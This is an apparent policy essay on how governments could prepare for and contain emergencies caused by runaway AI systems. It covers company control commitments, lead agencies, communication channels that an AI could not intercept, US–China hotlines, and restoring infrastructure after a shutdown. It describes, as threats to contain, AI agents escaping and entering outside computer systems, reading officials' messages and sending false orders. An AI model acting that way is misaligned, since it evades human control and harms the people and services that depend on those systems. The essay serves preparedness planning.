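The force's other main task is to turn the White House Accord on Super Intelligence into action. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page document on 29 September. Crowell & Moring list four layers of control that the companies promised:

- Internal controls monitor models in training and in use, and prevent them from hacking or otherwise getting unintended access to computer systems.
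- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
- An independent outside auditor checks them again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and oversees them.

The Accord had no firm deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it would introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the companies must also draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. It also reports that the board committees must meet by the end of January, but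 according to the White House statement that CNA quotes, the companies only "will aim to" have them meet.

The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. That is tolerable if they help write the standards, though they would then be judging their own work. The Accord is unclear about what happens to a company that misses a date.

The promises would help most before an emergency. A company with a working internal team should notice an escaped agent sooner than OpenAI did in July. But none of the four layers commits a company to notify the government, keep an engineer on call for officials or obey an order to stop. Amazon and Microsoft, which run the two largest cloud businesses, have not signed, although officials would need cloud companies to find and close the accounts that an escaped system was using. The Council on Foreign Relations'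 *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by a former AI chief at the NSA, argues that self-regulation can work but needs government involvement. An easy first step would be to add a short annex on emergencies that cloud companies could also sign.

### Britain's lead departments

Britain normally puts one department in charge of each type of emergency. For example, the health department leads on pandemics, with support from other departments. If the emergency is serious enough, ministers meet in COBR, but the lead department still does much of the planning and supplies most of the expertise. This arrangement makes one minister answerable and uses staff who know the subject.

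The lead-department model works less well when an emergency crosses several subjects or first appears to be a different kind of emergency. A runaway AI system that disabled hospitals would first look like a problem for the health department, then for the energy department when power stations failed, and for the National Cyber Security Centre once someone discovered the intrusion. In 2024, the official inquiry into Covid-19 recommended that Britain abolish the model for emergencies that affect the whole country and put the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them.

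AI falls between the two arrangements. In February, a minister confirmed in a written answer to Parliament that the science and technology department keeps an AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). By September, the Cabinet Office was leading on AI safety. The 2025 edition of the public National Risk Register treats AI as a chronic risk, as the 2023 edition did.

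The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has been pointing out gaps for more than a year. In September 2025 it found that Britain's government lacked the legal powers it would need to step in during an AI emergency, and depended heavily on companies' voluntary commitments, according to Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The first finding is slightly overstated, because ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act in an extreme case, but it is fair for the many less severe incidents.

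The centre followed this with a report on how the government could manage the risk of loss of control, which Longterm Wiki dates to 3 February 2026. Seventeen days later an MP asked what mechanisms existed to coordinate preparedness for such scenarios across government. The minister's reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), described research at the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems under control. It did not name a committee, a lead official or a plan. The government could have a secret arrangement, but a hospital manager would not know who was in charge under it.

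The UK Government (2026) has asked for views on its coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act. It could use the review to name who leads the response when no department is clearly responsible for an emergency.

### Disputed leads and secret information

In May 2017 the WannaCry worm, which copied itself from computer to computer and locked files, disrupted hospitals across England. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan but had never tested it locally, and that it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. Hospitals reported the attack to different bodies, including the local police. A private security researcher then stopped most of the spread by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran.

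The best remedy is to name a lead agency in advance that takes charge whatever the cause turns out to be. It could hand over in writing to a better-placed agency after, for example, 24 hours. The wrong agency will sometimes lead for that first day. If a faulty update had stopped hospital computers, cyber officials would spend the day running a response that the health department could have handled. But this would do less harm than leaving the response without a leader for a day.

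Secrecy causes slower and less visible failures. An intelligence agency may know which servers an escaped model is using but be unable to tell a hospital engineer who lacks a security clearance, because doing so could reveal its source. After Russian hackers used software from the company SolarWinds to enter nine federal agencies in 2020, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that agencies often found sharing information with each other slow and difficult.

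Agencies can prepare warnings that contain only what the recipient needs, such as an address to block, and get security clearances for two or three people at each important company beforehand. But every warning reveals some information, and a hostile state, or an AI system already reading the recipient's email, could use it to work out what the agency can see.

The government keeps some plans from the companies. Officials finished the framework for voluntary model reviews by 1 August, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the leading AI companies had not seen its details before a briefing, and that others might have to decide whether to join without attending one. Officials who want a company's help in an emergency should at least show it the procedure beforehand.

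Companies also withhold information from one another. The Accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring note that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A cautious lawyer might therefore stop one developer from telling another which stolen accounts an agent was using.

The Defense Production Act lets the US government approve an agreement among competitors and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under it. The government used this power in the pandemic to help distribute medical supplies, but the agreement took effect only in August 2020, months after hospitals had run short. An agreement for AI emergencies would have to be in place beforehand. The main risk is that companies will use the meetings to discuss prices or customers, so a government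 lawyer should attend.

### Networks too compromised to use

WannaCry also disrupted the response to it. Many hospitals could not email the national health bodies, because the worm had infected their systems or staff had switched email off as a precaution. Managers telephoned instead, and staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

This worked because the worm could not read messages or imitate a voice. A capable AI system in the same network might do both. It could learn which data centre the officials planned to disconnect next, or send a convincing order to reconnect one. Officials therefore need a way to communicate that does not depend on the affected network, and a way to check who is speaking.

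CISA runs a service that gives officials' calls priority on crowded telephone networks, but those calls still travel over commercial equipment that an intruder might have entered. It also coordinates a shared network of high-frequency radio stations, which can reach across the country without the internet or mobile masts. At 2,400 bits per second, a common speed for such radio, sending a 10-megabyte log file would take more than nine hours. Officials could use radio for decisions, which need only a few words, and send logs on drives by courier.

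Checking identity can be simpler. Each agency and company could keep a sealed list of code words, use each word once and replace the list every few months. Two named people could confirm any order to shut down or reconnect a system. The equipment is cheap, but somebody has to staff the radios, replace the lists and practise with them. Waiting for the second person to confirm could also delay an urgent order by ten minutes.

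Unspecified discoveries by AI companies raised doubts about older encryption methods. On 3 December, officials and the six signatories repeated the government's view that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This wording does not rule out a narrower threat, or a later one. Governments could protect the few most sensitive links with random single-use keys delivered by hand, but couriers and storage would make this far too cumbersome for ordinary traffic.

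### Depending on the company under investigation

In the July breach, officials depended on OpenAI to say what its agents had done, because its engineers knew the model and its servers held the logs. OpenAI also had strong reason to worry about lawsuits. A government in this position relies on a company that may be at fault to supply and interpret the evidence. Officials in RAND's European exercises had the same difficulty with the developer of the fictional model.

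CAISSI is the obvious place to build independent knowledge, but it is in poor condition. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Anthropic, at its May revenue rate, takes in that much in less than two hours. One director was fired within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research.

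Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Supporters answer that closeness to the president could bring the centre attention and money. Both may be right, but in an emergency the president needs an unaltered technical assessment. The centre could send its written findings to the lead agency and the relevant committees of Congress at the same time, though the White House would lose some control over when bad news came out.

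Private evaluators could do part of the work. Developers currently decide what these firms may see and can end the arrangement. The government could pay several evaluators to remain on call, get their staff security clearances, and have developers agree in advance to give them access during an incident. Matching the British budget would cost about $70 million more a year, on the same figures, and some of that would pay for staff to be on call when there is no incident. Developers would also have to trust outsiders with their most valuable secrets.

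Even good evaluators will need help from the company's engineers for the first few days. Those engineers may say little if an FBI agent in the room is collecting evidence against their employer, so investigators and responders should form separate teams. Congress could go further and make what engineers tell the response team inadmissible in court, while still allowing logs and other records as evidence. The government would get answers sooner, but prosecutors would lose some confessions, and a guilty company might use the arrangement to win sympathy.

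### When the lead agency has no money

The Department of Homeland Security went unfunded for 75 days in 2026 because Congress could not agree on money for immigration enforcement. Ferris, Raju and colleagues reported in *Congress votes to reopen key parts of DHS without ICE funding* that airports had long queues and that the secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had repeatedly warned that he was almost out of money. On 30 April, ten weeks before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, Congress voted to end the lapse.

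When government funding lapses, American law lets staff who protect life and property keep working, usually without pay until the lapse ends, while the rest stay home. For a lapse in autumn 2025, the Department of Homeland Security planned to keep only about a third of CISA's employees at work. So few people can answer calls, but they can hardly run exercises, update contact lists or visit power companies, which is the work that makes the first hours of a response go well.

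Congress created a fund in 2021 to help pay for responses to major cyber incidents, but the secretary of homeland security must declare an incident before the money can be used. Congress could also fund the emergency team for two years at a time, so that a budget dispute would be less likely to interrupt its work. Lawmakers would then lose some leverage over the department, and the team might spend carelessly if its budget were reviewed less often. A deputy agency with its own budget and a copy of the plan would also help if an attack disabled Homeland Security's networks, but more people would have to attend every exercise to keep that agency in practice.

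### One lead agency or a council

A response is faster to coordinate when one agency leads, because there are fewer relationships to maintain. If 12 agencies and six companies all have to agree their actions with each other, there are 153 relationships, compared with 17 if each deals only with the lead agency. The public also knows whom to hold responsible. But if the lead agency fails, the whole response can fail, and it may neglect what it doesn't understand. For example, a cyber agency might disconnect a cloud region without knowing that ambulance dispatchers relied on it.

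A council lets agencies and companies share what they know. After the SolarWinds intrusion, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence set up a joint group with help from the NSA, and each agency kept its own responsibilities. The Government Accountability Office found that a central forum improved coordination among the agencies and with companies, even though information moved slowly. The hackers were spies who had been inside the networks for months, so a few more days of discussion probably did limited harm. The same delay would do much more harm if an AI system were copying itself.

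A council can leave it unclear who is in charge, as the American response to Covid-19 showed. The White House set up a task force under the health secretary in late January 2020. Vice President Mike Pence took it over four weeks later, and in mid-March the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) took charge of the federal response. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office added the health department's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk government activities, partly because of unclear roles. A single lead would not have solved every problem, because the health department led at first and had too few staff and supplies for what followed.

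The evidence comes from only a handful of cases, none of which involved a runaway AI system. It favours having one agency make decisions that cannot wait, such as isolating a data centre, and having a council make those that affect the whole country or can wait until the next morning. The FAA did not need a vote from other agencies to stop departures on 13 November, but restarting hospitals, ports and payment systems in the right order would need many agencies.

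For the United States, Homeland Security is probably the least bad choice of lead. CISA already deals with operators of essential services and cloud companies much more than an intelligence director or a trade department does. The Pentagon has more money and technical staff, but many Americans would object to the armed forces giving orders to civilian companies. CAISSI could send experts to CISA's operations room, and the Super Intelligence Force could serve as the council, with the national security adviser settling disputes. Clayton would have to give up some of the prominence the president has just given him, and Congress would have to fund a department it left unfunded for two and a half months this year.

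## Cooperation between governments during an incident

A government with a good plan and clear legal powers may still be unable to contain an incident alone, because an AI system can run wherever someone has suitable computers. A lead agency in Washington, for example, cannot order a company in Singapore to close a server. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) estimates that the United States hosts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe about 5%. If the American government shut down every AI data centre in the country, about a quarter of the world's capacity would still be running, and an escaped system might need only a tiny part of it.

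Foreign-made machines create a similar dependence, because usually only the manufacturer can stop a whole fleet remotely.

Some containment measures also harm other countries. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted British banks and the tax authority's online services. A deliberate shutdown there could do the same, and British officials might suspect an attack if they had not been warned.

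### What a first call has to convey

The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a channel to China set up in advance, but they would still have had to decide what to say. If AI agents from an American company entered power networks in several countries, including China, Washington would have to tell Beijing what had happened, what it knew about the cause, what it wanted and which military movements were not hostile. The call alone could not show Beijing that the attack was unintended, because a government that had launched it deliberately could say the same things.

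| What the caller says | Why the listener may doubt it | What the caller could show |
|---|---|---|
| Agents have been entering power networks since 02:00 | The caller may be hiding how far they have spread | Internet addresses and file fingerprints to search for |
| As far as investigators know, nobody directed them | States routinely deny cyberattacks, and the investigators may be wrong | Damage at home, and a fingerprint of the logs |
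| Please isolate three named data centres for 24 hours | The request may be a trick to weaken the listener's defences or its AI industry | Similar data centres at home, already closed |
| Our ships are leaving port as a precaution | A real attack could begin the same way | Names, routes and times that the listener can check by satellite |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file gives a different string. If the US government reads out the fingerprint of its logs during the call and hands over the logs a month later, the Chinese government can check that nobody has edited them since the call, but not that they were accurate then. With a fingerprint of the model's weights, Chinese data centres could search for exact copies without seeing the original, but they would miss a copy in which even one number had changed.

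Closing data centres at home is more persuasive evidence that an emergency is real, because a government faking one would hardly want to pay for the closures, and other countries could detect the loss of network traffic.

How much proof a government needs before acting on another government's warning also depends on what it is asked to do. In the earlier shutdown calculation, closing one data centre for a day was worthwhile if the chance of a real $1.4 billion threat was above 11.5%, so Beijing could reasonably agree even if it thought the warning was probably false. The closure costs $129 million and would prevent $1.12 billion of losses if the threat were real. If every false warning would also let the caller do $1 billion of damage during the closure, the threshold rises to (129 + 1,000) / (1,120 + 1,000), or 53%. A caller should therefore start by asking for small, reversible steps that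 leave the other side's defences intact.

### Hotlines and unanswered calls

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments opened a direct line the following year. The line, commonly called the red telephone, carried text, which gave both sides time to translate and think.

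In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Soviet ships were watching the American fleet and might have seen the aircraft take off anyway, so it was worth quickly explaining that their purpose was innocent.

A hotline between the American and Chinese defence ministries, agreed in 2008, has a worse record. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Wei refused the call, and his ministry later said that the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The equipment worked, but China treated answering as optional and refused during a dispute, when a hotline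 is most needed.

Sometimes a state that has an accident does not promptly warn the other country affected. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately, and India publicly admitted the accident only two days later. Even when a state gives warning, the message may not reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the notice did not reach Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. Officers opened President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before the alarm ended.

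Such failures are less likely when governments use a channel routinely. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up centres, staffed around the clock, that exchange ordinary notices about missile tests and inspections. The staff therefore know the procedure and have little reason to read a message as hostile. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the United States and China need a similar habit of talking about AI.

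### The US–China channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese leaders first discussed an emergency line for AI in 2023. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that talks in Switzerland the next year went badly because the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Both governments returned to the idea in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the New York talks did not cover chip export controls.

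The White House announced an agreement with China on AI on 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, and China confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical. Both governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another session by or in November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American statement uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one uses "AI". China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it.

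The announcement left out most of what an official would need to know to use the channel. It gave no start date, no list of incidents that would justify a call and no indication of what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that on 17 November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

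Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, are in charge of the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. They can reach their presidents quickly, but neither runs a cyber emergency team. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety bodies. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution suggests that incidents affecting nuclear command systems go quickly to both leaders. The two suggestions are compatible, since technical staff on duty could handle most calls and pass the most serious ones to the leaders.

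Experts also disagree about what should trigger a call. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the agents in July had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, the break-in would have required a call under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's. Triolo's test is better for early warning, though it would produce more calls.

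Under either test, a government can pass on only what it knows. Triolo points out that both countries would first need to make their AI companies report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal requirement, so Beijing might have learned of the July breach from OpenAI's public announcement.

Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models, but should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Xi still told President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that they should coordinate against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts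 to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. A duty officer responding to an incident would therefore have no agreed text to consult. The two governments scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place.

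### Duties to report nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

In other fields, such as nuclear safety, states have accepted a legal duty to warn each other. The Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. Five months later governments adopted a convention on early notification. If a nuclear accident may spread significant radiation across a border, the state concerned must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries at risk "forthwith". It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then the likely cause, the expected spread and the protective measures it has taken. Each state must also keep a contact point open at all hours. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear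 weapons.

The International Health Regulations work differently because the danger of a new outbreak is often uncertain. A state has 48 hours to assess an unusual health event by asking four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

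If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. The WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them.

No worldwide treaty creates a similar duty for AI incidents. A future treaty could combine the two models by requiring notification as soon as an agent enters a computer abroad, as with radiation, and using four short questions to decide whether less obvious cases must be reported. It should also let victims and researchers report incidents, because in 2026 the developer's government was often not the first to know.

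Enforcement would be weak, as it is in existing systems. When the World Health Organization asked China about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020, Chinese officials took two days to reply. Reporting can also harm the country that does it. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, many countries banned flights from the region within days. A government that expected other states to block its AI companies after a warning would have a strong reason to delay the warning, so any treaty should limit how other states may respond.

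### Agreements drafted in advance

Players in RAND's European exercises knew they needed other countries' help, but negotiations during the crisis were too slow. Chatham House proposes that governments write "off-the-shelf" agreements before a crisis and activate them when one creates the political will. Its example is the Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft existed years before governments were ready to adopt the amendment in 2016.

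An emergency agreement drafted in advance needs fixed core obligations, agreed technical terms, bodies ready to enforce it, and optional parts so that governments can adapt it to the emergency. Governments could agree beforehand on "red lines" that activate particular parts. For AI, one part might cover isolating data centres, another sharing logs, and a third notifying neighbouring countries before a network cut. Officials would then have to fill in only the names and times.

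Ratification can be slow. The Kigali Amendment needed 20 ratifications to take effect, and the twentieth came more than a year after its adoption. Drafting an agreement beforehand will shorten the negotiation, but an AI emergency may be over before parliaments can vote. Governments would do better to sign and ratify, in advance, an agreement whose duties apply only once both sides, or a neutral body, declare an incident. This is politically harder because they would have to commit before knowing whose AI system had escaped.

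Chatham House also suggests using international organisations whose existing mandates let them act without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI. Negele and colleagues warn that consensus rules slow the European Union's response to geopolitical crises, and that member states hold many of the relevant powers in defence, intelligence and infrastructure.

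### What the AI security institutes can do

Several governments have AI safety or security institutes that test advanced models. An international network of these institutes formed in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. Members have run joint tests, and some have agreements with developers that give them early access to models. In an emergency, a British specialist could therefore call an American colleague who had tested the same model and ask what it could do, without going through the two foreign ministries.

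Most of the institutes are research bodies, so they cannot give companies orders. Their governments may also forget to involve them, as Australia's did at first in the Medicare case. China, the other country with leading developers, was not a founding member, so the network offers no direct route to it.

Chatham House wants the network to host rapid-response teams of technical experts, like those the World Health Organization convenes for outbreaks. It thinks these are most feasible among allies that already share intelligence. Such teams would therefore help much more with a copy of an AI system in Canada than with one in China. Chatham House suggests that countries such as Singapore and Switzerland could provide a neutral place for rivals to discuss a dispute. A forensic laboratory in one of these countries could examine logs that neither rival would trust the other to interpret.

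### The risk that a rival exploits or fakes a warning

A government that warns others about an incident also reveals to rivals that something has gone wrong, and perhaps how. If the US government admits that AI agents have disabled hospital networks, a hostile state could attack while officials are busy, or exploit the same software flaw. Players in RAND's European exercises debated whether to keep threat intelligence among trusted partners or share it widely, including with potential adversaries. A government can reduce the risk by sharing the network addresses to block and the software patch while withholding details of its own losses. Withholding a warning is also risky, because a state that finds another country's AI agents in its power grid before it receives an explanation may assume it is under attack.

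The problem is worse if the request concerns a copy of the model. To delete a copy of an American model in a Chinese data centre, Chinese officials would have to find its weights, and they could then keep them. The American government would have to choose between leaving the system running and risking that its main competitor would get very valuable weights. Inspectors from a third country could watch the deletion, but they could not prove that nobody had made another copy first. I see no good technical solution, but if the system is dangerous enough, letting China keep the weights would do less harm than leaving the system running.

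A rival could also send a false warning to make another country close its data centres or reveal what it can detect. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". The best protection is to check the warning independently and comply in stages. Beijing could block the listed addresses within minutes, look for the agents in its own networks, and isolate a data centre only if it found them. A state that lied would also find it harder to get help in a real emergency, though this would do little to deter a government about to start a war.

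### Action against servers abroad

If the other government refuses to help or does not answer, officials may want to disable the servers on their own. Hacking or bombing a data centre in another country without permission would normally breach that country's sovereignty. Governments disagree about how far this applies to hacking that does little damage. France considers that any unauthorised entry into its systems by another state may be a breach, while Britain has argued that international law contains no separate rule on sovereignty for cyber operations.

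The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar conflict in its first case. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Three weeks later Britain swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission. In 1949 the court found Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships. It also found that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by clearing the mines. By analogy, a state that knew an AI system was attacking other states from its territory should warn them, but if it failed to, they would not automatically be entitled to act there.

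Defenders of unilateral action can point to the legal plea of necessity, which allows a state to break an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, provided it does not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked Liberian tanker, to burn off the oil threatening its coast, and met no international protest. But the ship was in international waters and its crew had left, whereas a data centre in a foreign city may be running that country's hospitals. The foreign government would also see only an intrusion or an explosion, and might retaliate before learning the reason for it.

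A government can avoid most of these problems if the other country consents. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers. German police later used the servers to distribute a file that removed the malware from machines in many countries. Governments could also agree in advance on what another state may do to an escaped AI system on their territory. For example, they might allow it to send a stop command to a model made by one of its own companies, but not to enter any other system. Rivals are unlikely to agree to much more than that, so a government that wants to stop a copy on a rival's servers may have to either persuade the rival's government or risk a conflict with it.

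## Ending the emergency and giving up its powers

After a government has stopped an AI system, it still has to restore what it switched off and give up the emergency powers it used. Both are easy to delay, because officials will worry that reconnecting a network could let the system back in, and ministers can usually find a reason to keep their powers longer.

### The order in which services return

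Power, communications, payments, food and health care depend on one another, so a government cannot simply restore them one at a time. Most power stations need electricity from outside to start their pumps and controls. The engineers who restart them have to talk to the grid's control room, but the phone network also needs power. Lorries need fuel to supply the shops, and petrol pumps run on electricity.

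| Service | What it needs | How long it can manage without |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Some plants that can start alone, and working links to the control room | No time |
| Communications | Power | A few hours at many mobile masts, longer where there is a generator |
| Payments | Power, communications and the banks' data centres | As long as people have cash |
| Food | Refrigeration, fuel and payments | About four hours in a closed fridge, two days in a full freezer |
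| Health care | All of these, plus water and staff who can get to work | Days on generators, if diesel keeps arriving |

If services are restored in the order they depend on one another, power comes first and health care last. But patients can die while engineers work on the grid, so officials should send diesel, water and radios to hospitals at once. Engineers should first restore power to sites that help other services recover sooner, including phone exchanges, water pumps and fuel depots. AI services can come back last, except where a hospital or power company cannot run without them.

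After an ordinary blackout, engineers reconnect each section of the grid once it is stable. They would also have to watch each section for signs of a surviving AI system if the shutdown followed an AI incident. If a country divided its networks into 20 sections and watched each for 12 hours before connecting the next, reconnection would take ten days. Connecting five at a time would take two days, but a surviving copy could reach five sections before anyone noticed.

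### A blackout in Spain and a cyberattack in Ireland

At 12.33pm on 28 April 2025 the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds. To restore power, operators imported electricity from France and Morocco and used hydroelectric plants that can start without an outside supply. According to ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, Portugal had its transmission grid back at 12.22am and Spain at about 4am, more than 15 hours after the collapse. Many mobile masts ran out of battery power during the afternoon, and shops could not take cards. Hospitals ran on generators, but several people died, including some who relied on electrical breathing equipment at home. Spain's main business federation put the cost at €1.6 billion, about 0.1% of the country's annual output.

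Spain recovered quickly because its neighbours still had power and nothing was working against the engineers. Neither may be true in an AI emergency.

Ireland's experience is a better guide to restoring computers. On 14 May 2021 criminals encrypted the systems of its public health service, which switched off its whole network to contain the attack. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments. Six days later the criminals handed over the decryption key for free, but the service still needed until 21 September to decrypt all its servers and restore nearly all its applications, according to a review by the accounting firm PwC. By late 2022 the attack had cost it more than €80 million. After an AI emergency, a country could therefore have electricity again the next day but need months to recover its hospital records.

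### What backups would change

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that governments should expect to do this kind of repair regularly. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, whatever safety devices they have. Companies are now adding AI agents to power grids and supply chains that already fit this description. Jackson still wants prevention but thinks it will sometimes fail.

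Jackson recommends that infrastructure companies keep older or manual ways of working, even if these are less efficient, and that emergency services have communications that do not rely on AI. He also recommends that data centres be able to find and stop one customer's AI system without cutting off the others, which is hard today because the customers' activities are difficult to tell apart. State and local officials should find out in advance whether they may disconnect a building and how to do it. After a blackout caused by AI, Jackson expects repair crews to be clearing "information debris" out of the power company's management software, much as they clear trees from power lines after a storm.

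With such backups, a power company could serve its customers while investigators were still searching its computers. But the company has to pay for two ways of doing the same job, and staff forget manual methods they never use. Regular practice would help, though it would take up some working time.

Jackson also argues that resilience could give a country a competitive advantage. In his illustration, a country that gets advanced AI later than its rival still overtakes the rival because its accidents cost 5% less. How long this takes depends on how much accidents cost. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI brings each country $100 billion a year, and accidents cost the leader $90 billion and the follower $85.5 billion, leaving them with $10 billion and $14.5 billion a year. If the follower starts five years late, its total gains match the leader's about 16 years after the leader began. If accidents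 cost the leader only $10 billion a year, and the follower still 5% less, catching up takes 905 years.

The advantage is therefore large only if accidents destroy most of AI's benefits. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in milder futures, though his illustration doesn't subtract the cost of the backups. His simpler argument, that many of these backups would be worth having in any case, is more persuasive.

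### How long each power lasts

How an emergency ends legally varies much more than how it ends technically. The table covers the main laws and proposals under which a government might order a shutdown.

| Law or proposal | How long it lasts | Who can renew or end it | What courts may review | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (US) | One year | The president; Congress can end it, subject to a veto | Whether an order fits the statute behind it, rarely whether the emergency is real | None in the Act |
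| Section 706 of the Communications Act (US), for wire networks | Up to six months after the war or threat of war ends | The president, or Congress by law | Legality, and the amount of compensation | "Just compensation" |
| Civil Contingencies Act (Britain) | 30 days | Ministers can make new regulations; Parliament can amend or cancel them | Legality and human rights | The regulations decide |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | No limit | No renewal needed; the secretary can reconsider | The order, if the company petitions within 60 days | None |
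| Amendment NC12 (Britain, proposed by MPs) | No limit | No renewal needed; no rule on who ends it | Legality; the High Court can also vary enforcement measures | Only for enforcement measures |
| Vendor-related directions (Britain, proposed by the government) | No fixed limit | The minister can vary or revoke them | Legality | None in the new clauses |
| AI Act (European Union) | No fixed limit | The Commission | Legality, and the size of fines | Only for a serious breach of law by the Commission |
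| Emergency Response Law (China) | Until the danger is under control | The government in charge | Legality | For requisitioned property |

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to stop emergencies from running indefinitely. Congress could originally end one by a vote of both chambers, without the president's agreement. A Supreme Court ruling in 1983 made such votes invalid, so the president can now veto a resolution to end an emergency, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override the veto. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions.

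The U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress on every order, but sets no deadline for the report and does not make it public. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws. Only the company that received the order could use the bill's appeal routes, so a hospital that lost its software because of the order would have to find another way to challenge it in court.

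Alex Sobel's amendment, as published by UK Parliament, is better on openness because the minister would have to take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House as soon as practicable. But its compensation rule is strange. The High Court could compensate an operator whose premises officials closed because they suspected an offence, yet the amendment offers nothing to an operator that obeyed the original shutdown order. Parliament could fix this by making compensation available to both.

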